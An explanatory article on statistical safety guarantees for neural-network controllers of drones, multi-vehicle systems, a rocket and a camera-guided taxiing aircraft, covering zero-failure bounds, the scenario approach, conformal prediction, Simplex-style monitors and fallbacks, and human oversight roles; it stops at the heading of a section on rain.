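# Monitoring and human oversight of learned controllers with probabilistic safety guarantees

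## What a probabilistic guarantee for a learned controller says

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that steers a vehicle, an aircraft or a robot and is trained on data instead of following hand-written rules. Engineers also call its decision rule a policy. Learned controllers handle some jobs that hand-written ones do badly, such as flying fast through clutter using a camera. But nobody can inspect a few million trained numbers and predict what the machine will do in a situation it has not met before. Engineers therefore run the controller through many test cases and use statistics to bound how often it will fail. This bound holds only for conditions like those of the test, so a deployed system usually also needs a monitor that watches it in operation, a backup that takes over after an alarm, and a person with some power to intervene.

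In *ClearNav*, Azad, Huang and Li (2026) trained a policy network to fly a small drone to a goal through a space full of obstacles. The drone carries one forward-facing depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever lies ahead. At each step, the network receives the depth image, the drone's attitude and velocity, and a speed command that points straight at the goal. It returns a thrust and a heading. The speed command contains no information about obstacles, so the network must rely on the depth image to avoid them. The network has about 2.2 million parameters and was trained entirely in simulation.

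### Why not simply prove that it is safe?

Many neural networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass a positive input on unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once every unit is fixed as "on" or "off", the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can check easily. But n units have up to 2^n on-off combinations. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that the checking problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. The same researchers used an algorithm called Reluplex, which delays splitting the problem into cases for as long as it can, to verify properties of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. Brute force could have required checking up to 2^300 cases per network.

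The network is only one part of the control loop. A drone's controller acts, the drone moves, the camera captures a new image, and the loop repeats. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) points out that for a vehicle with non-linear dynamics, whether the whole loop stays safe is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Verification tools work around this by computing a set that contains every state the vehicle can reach, plus some it can't. If the set contains no collision, the vehicle is safe for the period considered. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the vehicle may be unable to reach that state.

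The tools have improved considerably since 2017, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. The competition's questions are narrow and have time limits. One of its networks has 138 million parameters, but the task is only to determine whether changes to pixels can alter the label it gives an image. Another task is to prove that a drone controller is stable over a range of states, but the drone moves in two dimensions and a shallow neural network stands in for its physics. A proof that a camera-guided drone never hits a tree would need a mathematical description of every image a tree can produce, in addition to the computation. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, find the same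 trade-off across robotics, where the methods with the most formal guarantees scale worst.

### Two probabilities

Engineers can often get a weaker statement with a standard form: with confidence 1 − β over the random choice of test cases, a new case from the same distribution fails with probability at most ε.

The drone's chance of failing on a new obstacle course is at most ε, the violation probability, if the course is picked by the same rule that produced the test courses (the sampling distribution).

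β is about the test. The testers saw a finite number of courses and may have drawn easy ones, and β caps the chance that luck of this kind produces a false bound. Suppose a hundred teams each have a drone that fails slightly more than once in a thousand flights, and each team runs a test with β = 0.05 meant to establish "at most once in a thousand". About five of the teams will pass and announce a bound that is false, and nothing in their own data will tell them so. Nor does a pass mean that this particular drone has a 95% chance of meeting the bound. That chance depends on how many good and bad drones go into testing. If all of them are bad, every certificate is wrong.

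Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, produced an early guarantee of this kind for a simulated drone that steers by depth images. Using 4,000 random obstacle courses, they showed with 0.99 confidence that the drone's average cost on unseen courses would be at most 21.55%, which they interpreted as getting through 78.45% of them on average. With only 1,000 courses, the bound was 26.02%. The actual cost on 5,000 new courses was about 18.4%, so the 21.55% bound held and was somewhat pessimistic. A follow-up, *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021), raised the guaranteed share to 83.24%, which is still too low for running a delivery service.

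### The zero-failure bound

The simplest route to a small ε is to run N independent test cases and see no failure at all. Let p be the true failure probability. One case passes with probability 1 − p, and all N pass with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is larger than ε, that is less than (1 − ε)^N. So the testers choose N large enough that

(1 − ε)^N ≤ β

and a controller worse than ε then has at most a β chance of coming through clean. Taking logarithms gives N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε). For ε = 0.001 and β = 0.05 this is −2.9957 / −0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the test needs 2,995 failure-free runs. At 95% confidence, 3/ε is a good approximation.

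| Violation probability ε | Clean runs needed, 95% confidence | Clean runs needed, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 69,075 |

Cutting β by a factor of fifty to raise confidence little more than doubles the number of runs needed, whereas cutting ε by a factor of ten requires ten times as many. This form of the calculation applies only if no run fails, but related bounds allow some failures if ε is larger or there are more runs.

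Some impressive-sounding records support only weak bounds under this formula. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) reports 20 real drone flights, covering 589 metres in all, without a collision. Setting (1 − ε)^20 equal to 0.05 gives an ε of about 0.14. Even if the flights were a random sample of the places where the drone will work, they would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a collision rate above roughly one in seven flights.

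### From one run to a fleet

ε is a chance per run, and the public meets the total. Engineers call the number of runs, hours or miles over which a failure probability applies the exposure. Over n runs the expected number of failures is at most n × ε. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 that comes to about 10% over 100 flights and 63% over 1,000.

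Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 runs a day, and the guarantee bounds the failure probability at 1 in 10,000 per run. This allows one failure a day on average. If the true rate equals the bound, only about one week in 1,100 passes without a failure. The true rate may be much lower, but the test gives no assurance of that.

The 3/ε rule gives the amount of testing needed for a stronger guarantee. A guarantee of at most one failure a year on average for the same fleet requires about 11 million test runs without a failure, as many runs as the fleet makes in three years. Meeting civil aviation's threshold for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per flight hour, would take about three billion failure-free hours.

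### What the bound assumes

The guarantee depends on undisputed algebra and on five conditions that may not hold: the test cases are independent, the distribution in use is the same as in the test, the controller has not changed since the test, the simulator is faithful, and failure is defined correctly.

Independence is easy to overstate. Azad and colleagues flew 2,304 test flights per policy through static clutter, eight flights in each of 288 scenes. Flights through one scene share its awkward gaps, so for a claim about new scenes the sample is closer to 288 than to 2,304. Had every flight been clean, the larger number would give an ε of 0.13% and the smaller one about 1%. (The paper's own significance tests are more careful still and count each of its 18 scenarios as one observation.)

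A change of distribution can do far more damage. The policy that Azad and colleagues used as their baseline succeeded about 99% of the time on scenes like those in its training. With no change to the network, its success rate fell to 90.3% on new arrangements of static obstacles and 64.0% with moving obstacles, which were absent from training. Veer and Majumdar state that their guarantee requires the same distribution in training and in use, and they give gusts of wind absent from the training data as a case it does not cover. The verified operating region is the set of states, inputs and surroundings for which a guarantee holds. A departure is operation outside that region, or under dynamics other than those the guarantee assumes.

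The guarantee also requires that the controller not change. After a software update, retraining, or a repair prompted by a failed test, the count of clean runs goes back to zero. Testing many versions also undermines the guarantee, though less obviously. If a team tests twenty controllers that should all fail, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A certificate for that one is very weak evidence of safety if it doesn't mention the other nineteen.

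Thousands of runs without a failure nearly always come from a simulator, which simplifies the real system. ClearNav's simulator treats the drone as a point mass and computes its tilt from the commanded thrust instead of simulating its rotation. It varies gravity at random to account for errors in mass and thrust. On a real course with four obstacles, the ClearNav policy reached the goal, while the baseline grazed or hit the nets around the flying area. This result is encouraging, but one course cannot show how closely the simulated failure rates match those in real flight.

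The meaning of a guarantee also depends on what counts as failure. In the static tests, the baseline reached the goal in 90.3% of flights, collided in 8.2%, and ran out of time in the remaining 1.5%. Whether running out of time is a failure depends on the drone's task. Veer and Majumdar define cost as the share of a 12-second flight that remains when the drone crashes, so a late crash has a low cost. A drone that crashed four-fifths of the way through every course would have a cost of 20% and would satisfy their bound of 21.55%. Their figure is a valid bound on how early the drone crashes, but not on how often it crashes.

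### A monitor, a fallback and a person

Several of these conditions can lapse after the drone enters service, and ε, a number in a test report, will not change when they do. This is the reason for putting other components around the controller. The classic arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) describes as a way of combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It has three parts:

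- an untrusted controller, which performs well but comes with no guarantee of safety;
- a trusted fallback, simpler and usually less capable;
- a monitor, which decides which of the two is in charge.

Simplex predates today's learned controllers. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted factories to be able to upgrade control software without stopping the plant, so the untrusted part was the new program. In their demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the control software and added any bugs they liked, and these changes could improve the control but not make it worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues, including Sha, applied the idea to a semiconductor process in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998), which became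 the usual paper to cite for it.

For the drone, the fallback might be to brake and hover, and the monitor might check whether the drone can still stop before the nearest obstacle. A fighter jet cannot hover, so the ground-collision system Auto GCAS uses a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre instead (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). In the original Simplex design, the fallback kept control permanently once it took over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues adapted the design to neural networks and added a way to hand control back and retrain the network in operation (*Neural Simplex Architecture*, 2019). Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues still choose Simplex as the run-time layer for systems that contain large language and vision models (*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, 2026).

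This approach is attractive because nobody has to prove anything about the network, but it requires the monitor to switch in time and the fallback to work from wherever it takes over, and both requirements are demanding. Sha and colleagues assume that the state of the plant is observable, which is reasonable for a pendulum. But ClearNav's camera covers only 89 degrees, so a monitor that relies on it can't detect a branch to the side. A monitor can also miss a real departure or failure, or raise a false alarm. Making it more sensitive reduces misses but adds false alarms, and too many of these can keep a drone from reaching its destination.

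People can have different roles in this arrangement. A constant supervisor acts as the monitor and often as the fallback too. Such a person can do less when the system moves fast. A drone flying at 5 metres per second covers five metres during a one-second reaction and needs several more to stop.

When a human helper is on call, an automatic monitor watches the policy and halts it so that the helper can step in, as in the run-time monitoring that Manganaris and colleagues survey. One helper can then serve many machines. But the helper gets no alert when the monitor misses a problem, and each machine needs a safe way to wait for help.

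The third position is an authority, which permits operation under stated conditions and withdraws permission when the evidence changes. The system administrator in Sha's factories had an early, limited version of this role, deciding which variables the system would monitor and how many hardware failures it had to tolerate. An authority works over days or months from accumulated records. It can ground a fleet whose failure rate turns out to be ten times the certified rate, but it acts too slowly to prevent a crash two seconds away.

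## Collision-avoidance, rocket-landing and drone-racing policies certified by sampling

A learned controller that copes with most situations usually fails in a few, and one failed run is enough to rule out the zero-failure bound. Engineers can then make a weaker claim by marking out the starting states from which the controller appears safe, testing only those, and accepting a somewhat larger ε for each failure. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) does this for three simulated vehicles that must avoid one another and for a simulated rocket that must reach a landing zone. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) uses regions tested by sampling to decide, during a simulated race, whether a drone's learned policy should keep control.

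### From a learned value to a certified region

The three vehicles move at constant speed and can only steer. Each has two position coordinates and a heading, so nine numbers describe the state of the system. Two vehicles collide when they come within 0.25 units of each other. The value of a state is the smallest distance that would ever separate any two vehicles if all three steered as well as possible from that state, minus the collision distance. The vehicles can avoid a collision if the value is positive, but not if it is negative.

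The value obeys a differential equation, which a computer can solve on a grid of states. But the grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions and becomes impractical above about five. With nine dimensions and a hundred points along each, it would have 10^18 grid points. Lin and Bansal therefore use DeepReach, which trains a neural network to satisfy the equation approximately. The network maps a state to its value, and the resulting policy steers the vehicles at each moment in the direction that raises the value fastest.

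Because the network is only approximate, some states with a positive learned value still lead to collisions. Lin and Bansal bound their share as follows:

1. They pick a threshold and claim as safe every starting state whose learned value exceeds it. A higher threshold gives a smaller, more cautious region.
2. They draw N states independently from this region.
3. They simulate the learned policy from each state until the time limit.
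4. They count the runs that end in a collision, and call this number k.
5. They choose an ε that satisfies the inequality

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. With confidence 1 − β, the unsafe share of the region is then at most ε.

The left-hand side is the probability of k or fewer failures in N runs if the true failure rate is ε. When this probability is below β, a failure rate of ε or worse would rarely have produced such a good result. With k = 0 only the first term remains, (1 − ε)^N, which is the zero-failure bound again. Suppose there are 1,000 runs and β is 0.05:

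| Failures k in 1,000 runs | Observed failure rate | Bound ε at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.69% |

If the true failure rate were 1.05%, as in the row for five failures, a thousand runs would produce 10.5 failures on average, and would produce five or fewer only about 5% of the time.

A run counts as a failure even if better steering would have saved the vehicles. This is useful because the bound then covers the policy that will steer the vehicles, including its mistakes.

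The inequality comes from the scenario approach, in which a designer who wants something to work in nearly all conditions draws N conditions at random and finds the best design that works in all of them. A few unusual conditions can force a poor design, so a 2011 theorem by Marco Campi and Simone Garatti lets the designer discard k of them in exchange for a larger ε. For the same N and k, ε is also larger when the design has more adjustable parameters, because a more flexible design can fit the particular sample too closely. Lin and Bansal's problem has one parameter, the lowest clearance that the policy must achieve. With three parameters, the same five failures in a thousand would give an ε of about 1.8%.

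### How much the certified regions grew

Lin and Bansal ran 3,684,118 simulations for the three vehicles. The zero-failure formula requires that many runs without a failure for an ε of 0.001% when β is 10^-16, which is small enough that an unlucky sample is not a practical concern. An earlier method of theirs, which accepts only regions where no run fails, certified a volume of 0.56 (apparently a share of all the states considered) as 99.999% safe. When they allowed some failures, they could certify a volume of 0.81 as 99.974% safe.

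The certified region grew by 45%, but the bound on failures grew 26-fold. In 10,000 starts drawn at random from the certified region, the expected number of collisions is at most 0.1 for the smaller region and 2.6 for the larger one. A designer whose vehicles can go elsewhere when they are outside the region may prefer the smaller one.

The extreme confidence level raises ε only slightly. In one region, Lin and Bansal counted 731 failures, an observed rate of 0.020%. At 90% confidence ε is 0.021%, and at β = 10^-16 it is about 0.027%. With millions of simulations, β rarely limits the result.

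The rocket has six state variables: two for position, two for velocity, a heading and a rate of turn. For the rocket, a start is safe if the policy reaches the landing zone from it. The network's values predicted poorly which starts were safe, so Lin and Bansal simulated the policy from many states and retrained the network to predict the outcomes. In training they gave over-optimistic errors a thousand times the weight of pessimistic ones. They used the retrained network only to redraw the region and did not change the policy. At 99.99% safety and the same β, the certified volume rose from 0.334 to 0.366. For the three vehicles, the same step raised it less, from 0.782 to 0.8.

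Adding no-go zones, including a 100-metre-high obstacle beside the landing zone, made the problem much harder. The original network yielded no region that met the 99.99% target. After retraining it, Lin and Bansal obtained a region with a volume of 0.19. Most starting states remain uncertified, though some of them may be unsafe under any controller.

### Split conformal prediction

Lin and Bansal also derive their inequality by split conformal prediction, which machine-learning researchers use to put error bars on a model's outputs. The user fixes an error rate α, then gives each of n test cases a score, with worse cases scoring higher. The user sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. A new case from the same distribution scores above this threshold with probability at most α.

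With 999 test cases and an α of 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest score, so nine scores lie above it. A new case is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and it exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top ten, which has a 1% chance.

That 1% is an average over all the sets of 999 cases the user might have drawn. About one set in twenty gives a threshold so low that new cases will exceed it more than 1.57% of the time.

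The scenario approach gives the same figures. Discarding the nine highest of the 999 scores leaves the 990th smallest as the highest, and this is the conformal threshold. With N = 999, k = 9 and β = 0.05, the inequality gives an ε of 1.57%. Lin and Bansal use this argument for any n and α to prove that split conformal prediction reduces to the scenario approach. For the vehicles, the score is the negative of the lowest clearance during the run, so collisions score highest.

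However, their conformal version sets α to (k + 1)/(N + 1), and the failure count k is unknown until the simulations are over. This is a flaw because the conformal guarantee requires an α fixed in advance, as Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) point out in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*. To use the observed count, the user needs a guarantee that holds for all N + 1 possible counts at once, which means dividing β by N + 1. For five failures in 1,000 runs, this raises ε from 1.05% to about 2.0%.

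Lin and Bansal's numbers remain valid for any region fixed before the sampling, because a third argument, the holdout method, gives the same inequality without the correction. In this method, engineers finish the design and then test it on a fresh sample. The number of failures then follows a binomial distribution, and the engineers do not have to choose an error rate beforehand.

### Average and case-by-case validity

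Nothing random happens in these simulations after the start, so a given starting state leads to a collision either every time or never. A bound of 0.026% therefore means that at most 0.026% of the region is unsafe, not that each start carries a small risk. The bound doesn't show where the unsafe part is.

In nine dimensions, that part can be large in every direction. If the certified region were a box, a smaller box in one corner with sides 40% as long would hold about 0.026% of the volume. The policy could fail from every state in that corner without violating the guarantee, in which case a shuttle service whose vehicles always started there would crash on every trip.

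Lin and Bansal's results suggest that errors cluster. For the vehicles, retraining changed the region most visibly where the third vehicle sits between the other two, and Lin and Bansal suspect that safety is harder to model there. For the rocket, much of the recovered volume lay in one part of the state space, and paths starting there leave the area the network was trained on.

If the test bounds the failure rate at ε, and no starting state is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most ten times ε. Engineers can also divide the region into parts and certify each one separately, but certifying a hundred parts to the same ε takes about a hundred times as many simulations.

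Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* that turning a sampled bound into a certain one that covers every state takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. It also requires an assumption about the dynamics, such as a limit on how sharply the outcome can change between neighbouring states. In *Certifiable Deep Learning for Reachability Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) limit how sharply the learned value can change, and obtain guarantees without a failure probability for a set of states. In a hardware test of their policy, one drone safely overtook another.

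### Choosing the region and changing the policy

Lin and Bansal propose using their bound to search for a region that meets a target ε. Trying many thresholds on one sample and keeping the largest region that passes can invalidate the bound, just as testing many controllers can. If the thresholds are fixed in advance, the chance of a false bound is at most β times the number of thresholds, so a tiny β helps. With β = 10^-16, the chance is still at most 10^-10 after a million thresholds.

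A fresh sample for the final region solves the problem at any β, but it uses up data. Dietrich and colleagues (2025) measured this tradeoff on a related task, predicting the region in which a simulated quadrotor will be after five seconds. They had 3,000 simulations and set β at 10^-9. Using 1,000 to construct the region and 2,000 to test it, they showed that the quadrotor would end up outside it at most 1.9% of the time. With 2,990 for construction and 10 for testing, the bound was a useless 87%. An older method, which uses all 3,000 for both purposes and corrects for the reuse, gave a bound of 5.1%. It took about five and a half hours because it solves the problem again for each sample removed, whereas the holdout method took under a minute.

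A new policy is a bigger change than a new region, because it can alter every path the vehicle takes. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an old bound makes a system unsafe. A quantity x starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below zero. The engineers' model predicts that a positive command raises x, but in the real system it lowers x. The first controller always sends the command −0.3, so x rises and every run is safe. The engineers measure the model's error in these runs and find that a bound of about 1.34 covers the error in 90% of the runs.

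A new controller then uses this bound as a safety margin in a control barrier function, a constraint intended to keep the system within its safe set. To satisfy the constraint with such a large margin, the controller must send a strong positive command, and x drops below zero in every run. The error bound was valid for 90% of runs under the first controller, but it holds for none under the new one.

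Their remedy is to change the policy in small steps. After each step the engineers collect new runs and find the error bound q for the current policy. The next margin must be at least q plus the largest increase in model error that the change of policy could cause. In their simplest version this gives

r_new ≥ q + κ |r_new − r_old|

where r is the margin and κ limits how strongly the model error responds to a change in it.

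The method was tested in a simulated maze with 17 round obstacles, using 200 new runs per step and a target of 90%. A margin measured once and never updated covered the model error in only 66.8% of runs. Updating it each time without the extra term raised coverage to 87.2%, and the full method reached 99.8%. All three controllers avoided every obstacle in this maze, although the two cruder methods lost the guarantee.

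The method requires a trustworthy κ. The general formula for κ contains a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run, so for long runs the method may allow hardly any change. For a large network that engineers retrain from scratch, doing a new set of test runs is probably simpler than bounding how much its behaviour has changed.

### A racing drone that checks its region in flight

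Smith and colleagues take their task from the 2024 paper by Li and colleagues. One drone must overtake another and pass through a narrow gate first. It must also avoid the air pushed down by the opponent's rotors, staying about 45 centimetres away horizontally when the two are level and further away when the opponent is higher. The state has 12 variables, three position and three velocity coordinates for each drone. A learned policy flies the overtaking manoeuvre. The fallback, a model-based controller called MPPI, simulates many random variations of a planned flight and favours those that score best.

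Every tenth of a second, the software checks the drone's state and selects one of four tiers:

| Tier | Where the drone is | Which controller flies | What supports the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ahead of the opponent, faster, and in line with the gate | MPPI, to keep it there | No sampled bound |
| 1 | Inside the global certified region | Learned policy | Sampled bound for that region |
| 2 | Outside it, but inside a local region certified on the spot | Learned policy | Sampled bound for the local region |
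| 3 | Outside both | MPPI, to steer back to the nearest certified region | No guarantee |

The global region is coarse and deliberately conservative, so it leaves out many states from which the policy would succeed. Tier 2 recovers some of them. The software samples states from a neighbourhood of the drone's current state and simulates the learned policy from each. It shrinks the neighbourhood and repeats the test with fresh samples until a batch passes or the software runs out of attempts. If the drone is inside the resulting region, the learned policy keeps control.

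Each batch contains 158 samples, for an ε of 10% and a β of 0.001. Smith and colleagues chose the smallest values of ε and β that their computing limits allowed in flight. If the region were fixed in advance, 66 clean runs would be enough for an ε of 10%, and 158 would support an ε of about 4.3%. But the software finds its region by trial and error, and Smith and colleagues leave a guarantee for the whole search to future work.

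Ten percent is a weak bound, and it applies only to states that the software draws at random. Smith and colleagues state that it does not apply to the states the drone meets in flight. Those states result from the drone's past actions and the opponent's moves, and may concentrate in the difficult part of a region. It is better to treat the certificate as a rule for switching controllers, and to judge the rule by how the drone performs.

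Smith and colleagues simulated races from 500 random starting states and counted a race as a success if the drone reached the gate safely and first. Their four-tier controller succeeded more often than three alternatives with conventional safety measures: MPPI with a safety filter, MPPI with penalties for unsafe flight, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning with a safety filter. It also beat the learned policy alone, MPPI alone, MPPI starting from the learned policy's plan, and a version of the switching system with MPPI in place of the learned policy, so both the switching and the learned policy contributed.

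A success rate from 500 races has a margin of error of up to about four percentage points, so small differences between controllers could be due to chance. The measure also counts both collisions and safe second-place finishes as failures, but an engineer concerned only with safety would want them counted separately.

Speed is a more immediate problem. The software has 100 milliseconds for each decision, but on a workstation with a powerful graphics card it took 126 on average, and the fallback alone took 158. A simulator can pause while the computer catches up, but a real drone would continue on its last command, and the delay would be longest when it had left the certified regions. Part of the time is spent recalculating the global region as the opponent moves. Smith and colleagues note that a computer with enough memory could store that region in advance and look it up.

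### If the state, the model or the fallback is wrong

The software needs both drones' positions and speeds to check whether the drone is inside a region. It has exact values in simulation but only estimates on a real drone, and near the edge of a region an error of 20 centimetres can make it select the wrong tier. Engineers could require every state consistent with the sensor readings to lie inside the region. That makes the check safer but hands control to the fallback more often. It also requires a sound limit on the estimation error, which is hard to establish for a camera whose images differ from those in the tests.

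Errors in the dynamics model are harder to detect because all the samples share them. The simulation treats each drone as a point that accelerates as commanded, up to 1 metre per second squared. At that limit, a drone moving sideways at 1 metre per second needs 50 centimetres to stop. If worn motors deliver 10% less acceleration, it needs nearly 56, and the target corridor extends only 30 centimetres to either side of the gate's centre. Running 158,000 simulations instead of 158 would increase the statistical confidence without correcting the error.

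The model also includes the opponent, which flies straight for the gate under a standard control law. An opponent that swerved to block would fall outside the test conditions, and the switching rule wouldn't detect this because it uses only the current state. A separate monitor could compare the predicted motion of both drones with their actual motion. But the fallback, MPPI, also plans with a model, and if it uses the same wrong model, it can fail along with the learned policy.

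The weakest part of the design is the fallback. Simplex relies on a trusted fallback, but here the learned policy has a probabilistic certificate and the MPPI controller that takes over from it has none. Smith and colleagues' condition for recovery to be possible is that the drone can reach a state in a certified region. But MPPI may not find a path there, or the path may pass through the opponent's downwash.

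This matters because the fallback is used often. In a timing test of 50 flights, it was active in 38% of the steps. The probability that a race ends in failure is at most the probability of a failure under the learned policy plus the probability of a failure under the fallback. Without a bound on how often the fallback fails once it takes over, its contribution could be as high as the probability that it takes over at all. If it took over in 30% of races, the guaranteed upper bound on the probability of failure for the whole race could not go below 30%, however small ε became in the certified regions.

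Engineers can avoid this by testing the complete system. They would fix all four tiers, draw starting states at random, run whole races and put the number of failures into the same binomial inequality. The bound would cover the fallback and every switch between controllers, so they would not need separate analysis. The 500 races are close to such a test. If 25 of them had failed, for example, the bound at 95% confidence would be about 6.9% per race. It would hold for races that start like the simulated ones, against an opponent that flies the same way.

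## An aircraft taxiing by camera when the weather changes

The simulator always gave the vehicles and racing drones their exact positions. An aircraft that steers by camera has to estimate its position from images, and the estimates can become much worse when the light or the weather changes. The standard research example is TaxiNet, an experimental neural network from Boeing. It takes a picture from a camera on the right wing and estimates the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance from the centre line) and the heading error (the angle between its nose and that line).

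A hand-written controller turns these numbers into a steering command. In a version that several research groups use, a simulated Cessna taxies at 5 metres per second and steers by the rule

φ = −0.74 p − 0.44 θ

where p is the estimated cross-track error in metres, θ the estimated heading error in degrees and φ the steering angle in degrees. An aircraft 5 metres to the right of the line and pointing 10 degrees further right steers about 8 degrees to the left. It moves, the camera takes a new picture and the loop repeats.

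This rule has no memory, so the harm from an error depends on how long it lasts. A single bad estimate causes one bad steering command, which the next picture can correct. But if every picture makes the aircraft seem 3 metres further left than it is, the aircraft will settle 3 metres to the right of the line. A steady heading error of one degree shifts its path by about 0.6 metres.

Verification researchers still use the taxiing problem. Ladner and colleagues include a taxiing network in the 2026 competition, with a generative network in place of the camera. The generator produces an image from the aircraft's position, heading and two other numbers, so a proof covers only the images the generator can produce.

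### Tests against Boeing's requirement

Boeing required TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centre line. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested it in the flight simulator X-Plane at random times of day and in random weather. Because they let the aircraft start up to 8 metres from the line, they relaxed the requirement so that it had to come within 1.5 metres in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. Over more than 4,000 runs, the aircraft met this requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time.

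The average concealed large differences between conditions. TaxiNet did well in the late morning but consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. It also did badly on clear afternoons, which was harder to explain because the images were bright. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. The aircraft also veered off at an intersection about 1,450 metres along the runway, where the painted markings vanished. Fremont and colleagues repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates. All the runs succeeded, so the fault lay with the network and not the controller.

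Retraining on a wider range of images raised the success rate to 82%. Another version, trained on extra images from around the intersection, reached 86% and left the runway in only 0.5% of runs, but it did worse than the other retrained networks along the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues call a 14% failure rate clearly inadequate for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet is a prototype Boeing did not intend to deploy.

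Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), in *SAVER*, tested a narrower claim. They started the aircraft 5 metres off the line, added random noise to every pixel and asked whether it would be within 1 metre of the line after another 100 metres, with a probability of at least 90%. Their ε is the largest error allowed in the measured distribution of final positions, which gives a different sample size from the zero-failure bound:

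N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, this method needs 381 runs, which took two hours. The aircraft did not meet the specification, so Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues calculated how much wider the band would have to be. This method gave an extra 0.9 metres on each side, and a scenario method that needs 126 runs gave 1.25 metres.

The smaller figure is the width of the band that contained 90% of the simulated runs, but with an allowed error of ten percentage points, the true share could be as low as 80%. The scenario method does support the 90% claim, because it widens the band to contain every run in its sample. Both results apply only to one starting point and one kind of noise, which varies independently at each pixel and is a poor imitation of rain or a shadow.

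### From misread images to a failure probability

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculated the chance of leaving the taxiway without simulating a camera at all:

1. They divided the aircraft's position into five bins, from far left to far right, and its heading into three: left, straight and right.
2. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often each true bin produced each estimated bin.
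3. They converted the counts into probabilities. When the aircraft was pointing straight, for example, the network chose "straight" for 67.5% of images, "left" for 30.4% and "right" for 2.1%.
4. They added simple rules for how the controller responds to an estimate and how the aircraft then moves from bin to bin.

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. A program can then calculate the probability that the chain reaches a failure within a given number of moves. Păsăreanu and colleagues considered two failures: straying more than 8 metres from the centre line, which puts the aircraft off the taxiway, and turning more than 35 degrees from it, which makes the aircraft hard to steer back.

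Their published tables are enough to follow the calculation. An aircraft on the line and pointing straight should keep going straight, but it does so only 61% of the time. It steers right 27% of the time and left 12%. To leave the taxiway on the right, it must first steer right by mistake and then twice fail to correct, which has a probability of 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172, or about 0.9%. The same sequence on the left has a probability of less than 0.01%, because the network recognises a left heading 96% of the time and a right heading only 52% of the time. On average, the aircraft breaks one of the two limits after about 46 moves.

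Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. They took a separate set of 5,554 images and looked for patterns of activity inside the network that accompanied errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. The guard rejects any image that produces one of these patterns, and the camera takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system aborts.

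The guard accepted 82.1% of the images, and on these the network chose the right heading bin 76% of the time, up from 70%. In the chain, this gain lowers the probability of leaving the taxiway within three moves from 0.9% to 0.4% and raises the average number of moves before a failure from 46 to about 87.

If the pictures were independent, the chance of an abort would be 0.179 to the tenth power, or about 3 in 100 million. But if a shadow causes the first rejection, it will still be there when the camera takes the next picture, so the actual chance may be higher.

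The probabilities in the tables are estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a second program to calculate confidence intervals, at levels from 95% to 99%, but it could handle only three moves within two hours. Even for three moves, they had to leave out every type of misreading that never occurred in the data. For example, none of the 398 images from the far left produced an estimate to the right of the line, but by the 3/ε rule the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%. In the one small case where they could include such misreadings, the interval barely changed.

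### When it starts to rain

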